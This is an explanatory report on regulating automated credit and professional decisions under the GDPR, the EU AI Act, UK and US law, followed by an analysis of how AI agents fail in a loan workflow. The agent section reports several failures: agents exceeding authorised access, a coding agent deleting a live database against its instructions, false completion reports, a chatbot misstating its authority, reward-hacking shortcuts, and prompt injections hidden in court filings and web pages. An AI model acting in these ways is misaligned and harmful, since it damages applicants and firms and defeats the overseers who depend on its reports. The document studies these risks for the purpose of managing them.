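The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. One change would clarify that a firm may use an automated decision to enter into a contract even where a human could have made it. Business groups liked the idea, but digital rights groups did not. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that the member states' first compromise text appeared to have removed the changes to Article 22.

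None of this is law yet. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Those talks may be slow, because the Parliament's political groups were still far apart in early October (Ströbele Romero, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, 2026). Article 22 therefore still applies in its original wording, as interpreted in the two judgments.

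The UK went further with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with new Articles 22A to 22D. These have applied since February 2026. Firms no longer have to fit one of the three exceptions to make significant decisions by software alone, and can rely on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data. They must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A stricter rule, closer to the old prohibition, still applies to decisions based on sensitive data such as health records.

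The UK Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. When a firm judges whether its staff were meaningfully involved, it must consider how far it reached the decision through profiling. UK courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account but don't have to follow it. A British applicant refused with a score of 580 can still ask for a person to review the decision. The main change is that the lender no longer has to show that automating the decision was necessary.

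### The AI Act's list of high-risk uses

A system can be high-risk under the AI Act in two ways. It can be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside body's assessment before sale, which is how many medical devices qualify. Or it can have a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act. For regulated professions, the most important entries in that list are:

- evaluating the creditworthiness of individuals or establishing their credit score;
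- assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance;
- recruiting people, and making decisions about promotion, dismissal, the allocation of tasks or performance at work;
- helping courts, or bodies that settle disputes out of court, to research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case.

Annex III also covers eligibility for essential public benefits and the triage of emergency patients. The list is closed, so a use can be dangerous without being on it. For example, the justice entry doesn't cover a law firm that uses AI to research a client's case, because the firm isn't acting for a court.

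The most detailed guide to the list of high-risk uses is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation on 19 May. Under the draft, whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, as defined by its provider. The provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system. A lender that builds and uses its own score is both provider and deployer.

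Under the draft, adding human involvement doesn't by itself change a system's class, because it doesn't change what the system is for. This is the biggest difference from the GDPR. If a loan officer truly reconsiders every file, the lender may escape Article 22, but its credit-scoring system remains high-risk under the AI Act. The Commission treats human oversight as one of the duties that follow from a high-risk classification.

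### Four exemptions and the profiling rule

Article 6(3) of the Act lets a provider exempt a system with a listed purpose if it does no more than one of four limited jobs. The Commission's draft gives examples of each:

| Exempt job | Example that could qualify | Example that would not |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Flagging incomplete forms for return to the applicant | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
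| Improving the result of finished human work | Pointing out contradictions in a completed decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Checking completed eligibility decisions for inconsistency | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
| Preparing for an assessment | Finding the relevant legal provisions for a case handler | Recommending how to decide the case |

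The exemptions are all for systems that do not materially influence the outcome. Providers assess this themselves and must document the assessment. The Commission wants them to read the exemptions narrowly.

A system that profiles people doesn't qualify for any of the exemptions. The Act borrows the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person. A personal risk score meets that definition. This rule fits the purpose of the exemptions. A program that puts documents in order leaves the evaluation to somebody else, but a score is an evaluation and can shape a decision even when its provider calls it preparation.

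A system can lose an exemption by profiling people other than those the decision is about. In one of the Commission's examples, an employer uses software to check whether its hiring decisions are consistent with past ones, which could qualify for an exemption. But the software also evaluates the personal characteristics of the employer's own recruiters, who conduct the interviews. That is profiling, so the software loses the exemption.

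Profiling makes a system high-risk only if the system's purpose is also on the list. A bank that sorts customers by their habits to send them different advertisements is profiling them, but the Commission does not count this under the list's credit entry as long as the sorting plays no part in assessing creditworthiness.

### The loan application under the test

Applied to the £8,000 loan, the draft gives these results:

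| Use of AI | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting the reply after an officer has decided | No | The software doesn't assess creditworthiness |
| Scoring the applicant for an officer to consider | Yes | It scores an individual, and the officer's role doesn't change its purpose |
| Declining everyone below 600 automatically | Yes | It has the same purpose |
| Running the whole application with an agent | Yes, as one system | The linked parts jointly serve credit scoring |
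| Assessing companies only, from their accounts | No | It doesn't evaluate an individual |
| Detecting forged payslips | No | The Act excludes the detection of financial fraud |

Under the Commission's draft, components that jointly serve a high-risk purpose form one high-risk system, and the Commission expressly applies this to agents. The lender therefore can't avoid the duties by splitting the agent into separate tools. The component that turns bank statements into an income figure could qualify as a narrow procedural task if it stood alone, but it misread £3,200 as £2,300, and the score depends on its output. A separate program that handles complaints after the decision can stay outside that system, provided it doesn't reassess the applicant's creditworthiness.

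The exclusion for company lending covers even some personal assessments. If the applicant ran a limited company and wanted the £8,000 for the business, a system that assessed only the company's accounts would not be high-risk. The Commission also places an owner who backs a company loan outside the credit entry, even if the lender assesses her personally, because the company is the main beneficiary. This is questionable, since she could lose her savings if the company failed. The draft is also unclear about sole traders. It counts them as individuals, but includes an example in which scoring the owner of an unincorporated business from business data alone is not an evaluation of an individual.

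The purpose of the loan matters too. The Act is concerned with access to essential services, and the Commission excludes "special loans, such as leisure/travel loans". A score used only for holiday loans would therefore be outside the list, but the provider has to prove that this is its only intended use. A lender offering general-purpose loans can't prove this, because it also uses the score for people who need to repair a boiler.

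A lender with a simple scorecard might also argue that it is not an AI system under the Act. The Commission's separate 2025 guidance on what counts as an AI system excludes some long-established statistical methods and mentions logistic regression among them. It is far from clear that this exclusion covers a model that scores people for credit. If it did, two lenders could use the same threshold and refuse the same applicants, but only one would be subject to the Act. The GDPR would apply to both because it doesn't depend on how complicated the calculation is.

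### High-risk in law and harmful in practice

The Dutch tax authority's childcare benefits model, one of the most harmful cases, would almost certainly be high-risk today, since the draft includes software that flags benefit applications for possible fraud even when a human case handler takes over. A private lender's fraud detector is exempt because the Act's entry on credit has an exception for financial fraud, which its entry on public benefits lacks.

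The status of a tool like nH Predict, which estimated how long older Americans would need care after hospital, is less certain. The Commission puts handling health insurance claims outside the insurance entry because it considers checking whether a policy covers a claim different from assessing risk or setting a price. A European insurer could therefore use software to cut off a patient's rehabilitation without the software counting as high-risk, though the benefits entry might apply if the insurer was running the scheme for a public authority. Most firms would regard using software to cut off care this way as high exposure. Car and home insurance are also outside the entry, even if the pricing is fully automated.

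Accountants are affected less often than lenders. In another of the Commission's examples, an accounting firm uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering. The system isn't high-risk under the law enforcement entry because the firm acts on its own behalf and not for the police.

### Duties that follow from the label

High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must do a lot of work before selling or using them. A provider must run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use, check that its data are relevant and sufficiently representative, and test it for accuracy, robustness and security. The provider must also write technical documentation and instructions, design the system to keep logs, assess whether it meets the Act's requirements and register it in an EU database. Once the system is in use, the provider must monitor it and report serious incidents.

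Deployers have fewer duties. They must follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people when it is used to make or help make decisions about them. Those that use AI to assess individuals for credit, or for life and health insurance, must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. Under Article 86, a person who suffers a legal or similarly significant effect from a decision can ask the deployer to explain the decision's main elements and the system's role in it. This right applies even when a human made the decision, so it covers refusals that Article 22 of the GDPR does not. Deployers that breach these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

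Article 14 deals with human oversight. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that suit its risks, its autonomy and the setting. Those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
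- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

The deployer has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The lender's officer would need to see that the software had used an income of £2,300, have the payslips to hand, and be free to reverse the refusal. An officer who sees only "580: decline" and an "approve" button can hardly interpret the output, let alone correct it. But Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a lender could provide all of this and still have officers who miss most of the mistakes.

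### Postponed or too broad?

Providers and deployers don't have to meet these duties yet. The Annex III rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The Omnibus has been in force since 27 July 2026 and is separate from the unfinished GDPR reform.

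The official reason for the delay is that the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one on quality management in October 2026 but were still developing the rest. A provider that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the Act, so without them it has to work out for itself what "sufficiently representative" data or "effective" oversight means.

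Law firms mostly advise clients to treat the EU AI Act delay as temporary. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* stresses that the core requirements survive and the duties already in force continue. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* notes that the detailed guidance businesses had asked for arrived in the same week as the delay.

Critics who think the category is too broad can point to one of the draft's own examples, a chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular application for care benefits. The case handler makes the decision and remains responsible for it, but the Commission classes the chatbot as high-risk because its answers materially influence the result. On that reading, a public office might need the full set of documents for a tool that does roughly what a colleague does when answering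 the same questions.

The objection is weaker for credit scores. A score that regularly determines who gets a loan is close to the core of what the Act is meant to regulate, and the draft already excludes company lending, fraud detection, separate pricing tools and holiday loans. The claims-handling example suggests that the category is too narrow in places. Its boundaries seem a bigger problem than its size, because they depend more on the wording of the list than on the harm an error could do.

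A high-risk system that a financial institution puts into service before the rules apply doesn't have to comply unless its design later changes significantly. The 16-month delay therefore exempts more credit-scoring systems, possibly for years. Lenders rebuild their models as customers and the economy change, so how long the exemption lasts depends on what counts as a significant change. The Commission says the banking rules on material changes to credit models will be relevant to that question.

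The guidelines are not yet final, and in early December the May draft still appeared to be the latest text. The consultation closed on 23 July 2026 after an extension, and the Commission said it would adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to the compliance software company Secure Privacy. The final version won't bind the courts. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, though it expects national authorities to follow the Commission's reading.

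### Reasons for refusal in the United States

The US has no federal equivalent of Article 22 or the AI Act's high-risk list, but it has required lenders to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or tell her that she can request them. Saying that she failed to reach the qualifying score isn't enough. If the lender relied on a credit bureau's report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the bureau, disclose any credit score it used and tell her that she can dispute errors in the report.

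These duties apply whether a person or a program made the decision, so there is no need to settle how much human involvement is enough. But the reasons can be brief. An American lender could tell our applicant that her income was insufficient for the amount of credit requested, which is one of the reasons on the rule's sample form. It wouldn't have to add that it had used £2,300. She might suspect a mistake, but she would have to ask about it. Federal credit law also gives her no general right to have a person reconsider the refusal.

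Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 covering "consequential decisions" in areas such as lending, insurance, health care, employment and legal services. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to carry out impact assessments. The legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026, before it had taken effect, with a narrower one that starts on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care and the impact assessments, and focuses on notices, explanations of adverse decisions, the correction of wrong data and human review.

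California's privacy regulator has taken an approach closer to the GDPR's. Its rules on automated decision-making technology cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care, and businesses already using such technology must comply by 1 January 2027. Businesses must notify people beforehand, explain the logic on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. The rules apply only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

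A Californian business can therefore take a score outside these rules by having a competent person review it, but that review would not change the score's class under the AI Act. Although the rules cover lending, they may also give borrowers only limited protection, because California's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on financial privacy. That information includes most of what a consumer lender collects on a loan application. A Californian refused a loan over a score of 580 would probably have to rely on the reasons that federal law requires the lender to give.

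## How an agent carries out a workflow and where it fails

The laws described so far deal mostly with a judgement about the applicant, such as a score or a refusal. An agent also acts on that judgement. It writes to her, leaves a search on her credit file and may pay her £8,000, and any of these actions can go wrong even if the score is right.

### One run on the loan file

An agent works in a loop. The language model receives a text containing the goal (process this application and close the file), the lender's rules and a list of tools. It writes a plan, usually a few lines long, and then a tool call. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, runs the call, because the model can't query a credit bureau or move money itself. The harness adds the result to the text and returns it to the model, which writes the next call. If the bureau reports no match for the applicant, the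 model can change the plan, check her address and try again.

The run ends when the model produces a final message instead of another tool call, or when the harness reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. Without a limit, some runs would never end. The consultancy Deloitte warns banks about endless task loops that are hard to detect and harder to unwind.

For the £8,000 loan, a full run might look like this:

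| Step | What the agent reads | What it changes | Can the lender undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the application | Form and bank statements | Nothing | Nothing to undo |
| Ask for a missing payslip | Contact details | Sends her a message | No, but it can send a correction |
| Query the credit bureau | Her credit report | Sends her details to the bureau and leaves a search on her file | Perhaps the search, but not the disclosure |
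| Obtain the score | Income, rent and debts | Writes the score to the loan file | Yes |
| Apply the lending rules | Score and loan file | Writes the decision to the loan file | Yes, until she hears about it |
| Send the decision | Decision and reasons | Sends her a letter | Only partly, as she may already have acted on it |
| Pay out the loan | Her bank details | Pays £8,000 | Often not |
| Close the file | The whole record | Writes a final status | Yes, if the earlier version survives |

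These eight rows could easily take twenty tool calls. To get the payslip, for example, the agent has to find her email address, fill in a template, send the message, wait, open the attachment and extract the figures.

The hardest steps to undo are those that reach someone outside the lender. Changes to the lender's own records are easier to reverse, but only if the system keeps the old values. If an agent overwrites the income she typed with the income it extracted, it also removes the quickest way to discover that the two differ.

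### Why long runs fail more often

If each of n steps succeeds with chance p, and an error at one step makes an error at another no more or less likely, then

P(whole run succeeds) = pⁿ

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it will complete about 82% of twenty-step runs without an error. That falls to 36% if it gets each step right 95% of the time. To complete 99% of twenty-step runs, it would need to get each step right 99.95% of the time. The FSB notes that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and make an error in any of them. At 99% per step, an agent would complete 13% of 200-step runs without an error. A lender that used a twenty-step agent with an 82% success rate to process 5,000 applications a month would have about 900 faulty runs to find and correct.

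The formula underestimates the success rate of agents that notice and repair their own mistakes. If an agent repairs a share r of its errors, the success rate of each step rises from p to p + r(1 − p). With p at 95% and r at 80%, each step succeeds 99% of the time, which raises the success rate of the twenty-step run from 36% to 82%. But an agent can only repair errors it can detect. The bureau returns an error message if the agent misspells an address, but if it enters an income of £2,300 instead of £3,200, the resulting score looks normal. The agent also has to repair the error before the payment is made.

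The formula also treats all errors as equally bad, so an untidy file note counts as much as a payment to the wrong account.

Correlated errors are harder to deal with. If the agent gets every step wrong on the 5% of files with badly scanned documents, and makes no errors on the rest, its average success rate per step is still 95%, but 95% of runs now succeed instead of 36%. All the remaining failures affect applicants whose documents were badly scanned.

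*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on how model errors cluster. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a photograph. The questions came in 136 groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The paper also estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, which takes 16 right answers in a row. On that measure the five models averaged 86%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%.

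GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% on a single try, so if its answers were independent, pⁿ would predict about a 70% chance of getting all 16 right. It did much better because its answers to the same question tended to be right or wrong together. For the same reason, allowing it four tries at each question and counting any success raised its score only to 97.9%. Across different variants, however, failing one only weakly predicted failing the others.

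A loan run consists mostly of different steps, so pⁿ is probably a fair first estimate for it, before any repairs. But the test used single questions without tools, so it doesn't capture how an agent's steps depend on each other. The results on images apply more directly. Visual mistakes made up 73% of the wrong answers. On the 16-answer measure, the top nine models got 83% to 97% on text-only questions and 64% to 89% on questions with an image. A photographed payslip is therefore a riskier input than a figure typed into a form.

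### How runs go wrong

An error near the start can do a lot of damage because later steps rely on it. For example, an agent might record a monthly income of £2,300 from a payslip, then open a bank statement that shows £3,200 arriving every month. A loan officer might recheck the payslip, but the agent may treat the recorded figure as settled and attribute the difference to a bonus. The American Bankers Association's ABA Banking Journal (2025) calls this error propagation.

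Long runs make the problem worse, because a model can only take in a limited amount of text. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, explains that earlier models summarised their work when they ran out of room, and that each summary could leave out details. A summary would probably keep the figure of £2,300 but might omit a remark that the payslip was blurred. OpenAI's coding tool now lets the model keep notes and search its earlier text, which should help.

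Other failures begin with an instruction that a colleague would understand but an agent may misinterpret. A manager who tells the agent to clear all incomplete applications by Friday wants it to chase the missing documents, but the agent could also clear the queue by refusing every applicant. The FSB uses the term reward hacking for a related problem, in which a system finds a shortcut to a high score without achieving the intended goal. These failures may occur even when the software is working as built. Galletti (2026) argues in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* that an unexpected action in pursuit of an assigned goal can create weaknesses that a bank struggles to spot at the time, and that these can compound as the agent keeps working.

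Ordinary mistakes do more harm when an agent has more access than its task requires. The loan agent needs one applicant's file. If its login opens every file, one wrong digit in a reference number could send her refusal letter to a stranger or change the stranger's loan. Agents have also exceeded their limits when a task was hard. OpenAI tested this with difficult or impossible cybersecurity tasks, without the safeguards it uses in its products. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a big improvement, but OpenAI designed the test itself, and the results are weak evidence of how an agent would behave in a loan system.

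An agent can also follow instructions in a document it was only supposed to read, a failure known as prompt injection. The lender's rules and the applicant's bank statement both reach the model as text, and the model has no fully reliable way to tell which text it should follow. Loan applicants and litigants have an obvious motive to try prompt injection. SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026) describes a plaintiff who hid text in a court filing telling any AI system that read it to rule in his favour. The judge called this "serious litigation abuse" and barred him from filing electronically. *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026), by the law firm Harris Beach Murtha, treats it as the first such case against an American court.

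Some attackers have made money this way. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, summarises research by the security company Zscaler. Zscaler found two active campaigns in which hidden instructions on websites led agents to make unauthorised payments.

A false report of completion is harder for a supervisor to spot, since the report is often the only thing the supervisor reads. The loan agent can make one if the payment system doesn't respond, because it then has no confirmation that the £8,000 was sent. If it records the loan as paid, the applicant may be waiting for money that was never sent. If it tries the payment again, she may receive £16,000.

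*IR #011*, by the blogger astral100, describes how the chatbot Doubao promised a user, Mr Li, 600 yuan in compensation, claimed "full authority" and asked for his payment code. When the money didn't arrive, Doubao said it couldn't make transfers. Mr Li sued the operating company, and the Beijing Internet Court accepted the case. OpenAI reports that, on one of its own tests, GPT-6 Astra is three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misstate what it can do.

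An error can spread even when the work is split among several agents. One agent could extract the applicant's income, a second could score her and a third could check affordability. If the second and third receive £2,300 as a verified figure, their results will agree, and the file will look as though three separate checks support the refusal. The FSB adds that agents may interact in ways nobody anticipated, even if each one works properly.

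Checking with a different company's model helps less than one might hope. Kelly and colleagues found that models from different providers tended to fail on the same variant within a group of similar questions. In one spatial reasoning group, 15 of 18 models failed the same variant while mostly answering the other three correctly. A checking agent may still catch the error if it reopens the original payslip, but it has little chance if it reads only the first agent's summary.

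### Scores on professional tasks

Benchmarks of whole tasks come closer to real work than single questions do. The data company Surge AI runs several, and Surge AI's *DAYJOB* series covers tax, finance and health care. Its agents have to work out from a client's or employer's files what needs doing, and then do it. AutomationBench tests office workflows. *ShellBench* (2026), a study of agents on everyday tasks, describes its 600 public workflows, which contain misleading records and company rules as traps. The best published scores are:

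| Benchmark | Work tested | Best score | Model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAYJOB: Tax | 50 assignments with 1,789 files | 10.8% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Surge AI |
| DAYJOB: Finance | Corporate finance, banking, credit, investing and real assets | 42.5% | Claude Opus 5.5 | Surge AI |
| DAYJOB: Healthcare | Clinical, operational, insurance, pharmacy and compliance work | 48.3% | Claude Opus 5.5 | Surge AI |
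| HANDBOOK.md | Following a 100-page company handbook in five business areas | 52.3% | Claude Opus 5.5 | Surge AI |
| AutomationBench | 600 public workflows across 47 simulated applications | 41.4% | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI |

Scoring rules explain part of the spread. DAYJOB: Tax passes an attempt only if it meets at least 95% of the grading criteria, so a nearly perfect tax return can fail. AutomationBench runs fixed checks on the final state of the simulated applications, so an agent gets no credit for just claiming that it finished the task. OpenAI also reports a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, a test of general computer use, but that score includes partial credit. Partial credit is a poor guide for the lender, which still loses £8,000 if the agent gets only the account number wrong.

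*Work Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, lists Harvey LAB, a legal benchmark that grades documents and reports both the share of tasks passed and the share of criteria met. The two shares can differ widely if an agent must meet every criterion to pass a task. One sample rubric from *FinEvo-Bench* (2026), a set of financial workflows, has 32 criteria. An agent that met each of them 95% of the time, with independent errors, would meet all 32 in about one attempt in five.

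By the same arithmetic, an agent could score 42.5% in finance while getting most steps right. If each task had twenty equally hard steps, a success rate of about 96% per step would produce that score. That rate is respectable for drafting, where somebody can correct the remaining 4%, but poor for an agent that pays out loans unattended.

A test can also reward good work without measuring what the agent did along the way. *ShellBench* compares seven sets of professional tasks and finds that only AutomationBench has a safety component. *FinEvo-Bench*, which isn't among the seven, has 20 financial scenarios of six tasks each, and its graders check for decisions beyond the agent's professional role and for guarantees of credit approval. A loan agent that told our applicant she was certain to be accepted would lose marks there even if its analysis was flawless. APEX-Agents, a set of 480 banking,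 consulting and legal tasks, is also useful because it reports how often an agent succeeds in all of eight attempts.

These scores go out of date quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.8% on DAYJOB: Finance and 18.1% on AutomationBench, while GPT-6 Astra scored 37.3% and 41.4%. Surge AI's tables don't include the newer Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so the current best is probably higher. Surge AI designs and grades these tests itself, and sells data to AI developers. A qualified accountant with the same files and the same 95% threshold would also fail some of the assignments, but Surge AI gives no score for human accountants, so it is hard to know how bad 10.8% is.

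### Agents that caused damage

The best-documented loss happened in April 2026, when an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* identifies the agent as Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to IANS Research's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026), PocketOS lost access to its reservation system for more than 30 hours. Restoring the data from a three-month-old offsite backup took more than three days and left significant gaps.

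The agent deleted the data while trying to fix a credential problem, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. Sumsub (2026) reports that the agent's instructions were never to guess and never to run irreversible commands unless someone explicitly requested them. When asked to explain, the agent wrote, "I guessed instead of verifying," but that is more text from the same model and may not describe the real cause. The missing safeguards are fairly clear. PocketOS relied on a written instruction instead of a technical limit, so the deletion went ahead without anyone confirming it. The agent could also reach live data that its task didn't require, and the company had no recent backup out of the agent's reach.

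EconoTimes' *Axios Reports AI Agents Reached U.S. Bank Accounts, Sometimes Beyond Instructions* (2026) relays an Axios report that customers' own agents had got into accounts at major American banks by October 2026. The customers had generally given the agents access and their login details, but some agents appeared to go beyond their instructions. Bonk (2026), in *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts*, attributes this to sources at several banks. The reports give no figure for losses. The weak point was the shared login, because an agent with a customer's password can do whatever the customer can do online, and the bank may not be able to tell them apart. A separate login with narrower powers would have limited any harm.

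An earlier case involved a bank's own system, which did not plan its own steps. OECD's *Bank AI System Error Locks Customer Account, Triggers Public Backlash in Taiwan* (2025), another AI-generated entry, describes software at a Taipei bank that looked for suspicious transactions and wrongly froze a customer's account. He lost access to his money and protested by making 50 small withdrawals at the counter. If staff had checked the alert first, they might have prevented the freeze. A loan agent that acted on a fraud flag without such a check would have the same weakness.

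The life insurer described earlier, whose agents tried to enter systems they had no authority to use, found the problem in testing. Most publicly known losses happened outside regulated firms, probably partly because banks and insurers seldom let agents make payments or final decisions and have little incentive to publicise mistakes they have fixed. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the security company Cyera counted 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. Cyera sells products that protect against such damage, and a count of cases can't give a failure rate without the number of successful runs. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly*, written for chartered accountants, describes a photographer who asked an agent to sort his files and lost all of them. He accepted part of the blame for trusting it so much.

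### Where agents match or beat staff

People also make mistakes in long workflows, and pⁿ applies to a loan officer as much as to an agent. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, while the five best models scored 96% to 98% across the whole test. If anything, the choice of questions favoured the people, because the researchers wrote every question so that at least one earlier model failed it and kept only those that at least three of four people had answered correctly. But the people had no calculators, and each answered a question only once, so nobody knows how consistent they would have been over 16 answers.

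Before that filtering, people did worst on mathematics and reasoning and best on pictures, while the models did the reverse. For the loan file, this suggests letting software add up the applicant's debts and having a person look at the blurred payslip.

Some banks report good results on real work. In one of the FSB's case studies, a medium-sized commercial bank uses an AI assistant to prepare credit proposals for small businesses. The assistant cut the time for a preliminary proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes. It also matched manual review at spotting inconsistent data and possible fraud in every test case, though the case study doesn't give the number of cases. Its accuracy in extracting financial data was just over 80%. At exactly 80%, and with independent errors, ten extracted figures would all be right only about 11% of the time, so a tool that matches staff at one step may still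 be unfit to run another unattended.

Another large bank has an agent that searches for new fraud patterns and proposes rules to block them. Staff still approve each rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. Fraud losses fell by more than 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year compared with a year earlier, though other changes may have contributed. The bank monitors more than 80 million signals each day, which no team of analysts could read, so the agent isn't really replacing staff on this task.

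Agents and models also do well when people judge their finished work. In GDPval, experts compare a model's output with a professional's, without knowing which is which, on more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations. Towards AI's *TAI #183* reported that GPT-5.2, now several generations old, matched or beat the professionals on most of these tasks. But an expert can prefer the model's report and still find an error in it, so the win rate doesn't measure how often the model makes errors.

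Nobody appears to have published a field study that compares the error rates of agents and staff on the same live cases. The lender could run one, but it would first have to measure how often its own officers misread a payslip, which it may never have done.

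## What separates a human-reviewed draft from a score or an action

A loan officer and a model can make the same mistake reading a payslip, and the harm depends on what the lender does with the figure next. The table compares the three versions of the £8,000 application when the software misreads a monthly income of £3,200 as £2,300. It assumes that an officer needs about ten minutes to read a loan file.

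| | Drafting the reply | Scoring, with automatic refusal below 600 | Agent running the whole application |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI produces | A letter | A number | Messages, a credit search, a decision and perhaps a payment |
| When it takes effect | When the officer sends it | When the software compares it with 600 | As each tool call runs |
| Who can see an error | The officer, who has just read the payslip | The applicant, if the lender explains the refusal | The applicant, or someone who reads the log later |
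| What a check costs | A minute or two | Ten minutes, to read a file nobody has opened | Ten minutes, plus the time to go through about twenty tool calls |
| How many people one fault reaches | Few, because an officer sees every letter | About 100 a month, if it corrupts 2% of 5,000 files | The same 100, plus strangers if the agent opens the wrong files |
| Can the lender undo it? | Yes, by editing the letter | Partly, if somebody finds the mistake | Often not, once money has left |

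The officer can check the letter quickly because they have already read the file to make the decision. In the other two versions, the lender bought the software largely to avoid that reading. Reading 5,000 files a month at ten minutes each takes 833 hours, or about six full-time officers. A lender that keeps all six to check the scores may get more consistent decisions, but it saves hardly any time.

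### What makes a draft safer

A draft is safer when the reviewer can check it against something the model didn't write. For example, the officer can compare the income in the letter with the payslip in a few seconds. A second output from the same model doesn't provide that check. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When challenged, they submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such rulings.

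The reviewer should also be someone who could have written the text. An officer who writes refusal letters will notice if one gives no reason. A trainee accountant can confirm that every figure in a tax opinion matches the accounts but still miss that the opinion overlooks a relief the client could have claimed.

A draft should have no effect until a reviewer adopts it. She can take an hour or a week to decide, and until she adopts it, a mistake in the draft wastes only her time. A system that sends every letter at five o'clock unless an officer objects doesn't meet this condition, because the whole batch goes out as approved even if the officer is off sick.

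Finally, one identifiable person has to take responsibility for the text. If two people check it, each may assume the other checked it properly. Howden's *What are the biggest AI risks facing professional services firms?*, an insurance broker's advice to its clients, tells firms to record who reviewed a piece of work and when. ACCA's *Key areas of risk when adopting AI*, written by lawyers for members of the accountancy body, likewise says that accountants can't outsource their scepticism and judgement to technology.

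A bare score meets few of these conditions. A loan officer who sees only "580" has nothing to compare it with and couldn't have worked it out herself. If the software refuses everyone below 600, the score takes effect at once, without anyone adopting it. The lender can fix much of this by showing her the inputs and leaving the decision to her. She still can't recompute the score, but she can form her own view on whether to lend, which is what matters to the applicant.

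An agent may meet none of these conditions. Each tool call takes effect as it runs, the agent's own account may be the only record of the work, and the person nominally in charge may never have processed a loan. An approval gate, where the agent must stop until a person permits the next action, helps with the step it precedes. If the lender puts one before the payment, an officer can stop the £8,000 from going out, but the credit search will already be on the applicant's file.

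### Independent review in US medical device law

American law on medical software draws a similar line. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision-support software for clinicians from the legal definition of a medical device, which frees its makers from device rules such as approval before sale. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is guidance on how the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, interprets that exclusion. According to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the full text, software must meet four criteria to escape:

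- it doesn't process medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors;
- it displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline;
- it gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing the professional's judgement;
- it enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

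The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by identifying the inputs and describing the method, the data and the test results in plain language. The output should also show missing or unexpected values for the particular patient. These recommendations apply regardless of how complex the software is or whether it is proprietary.

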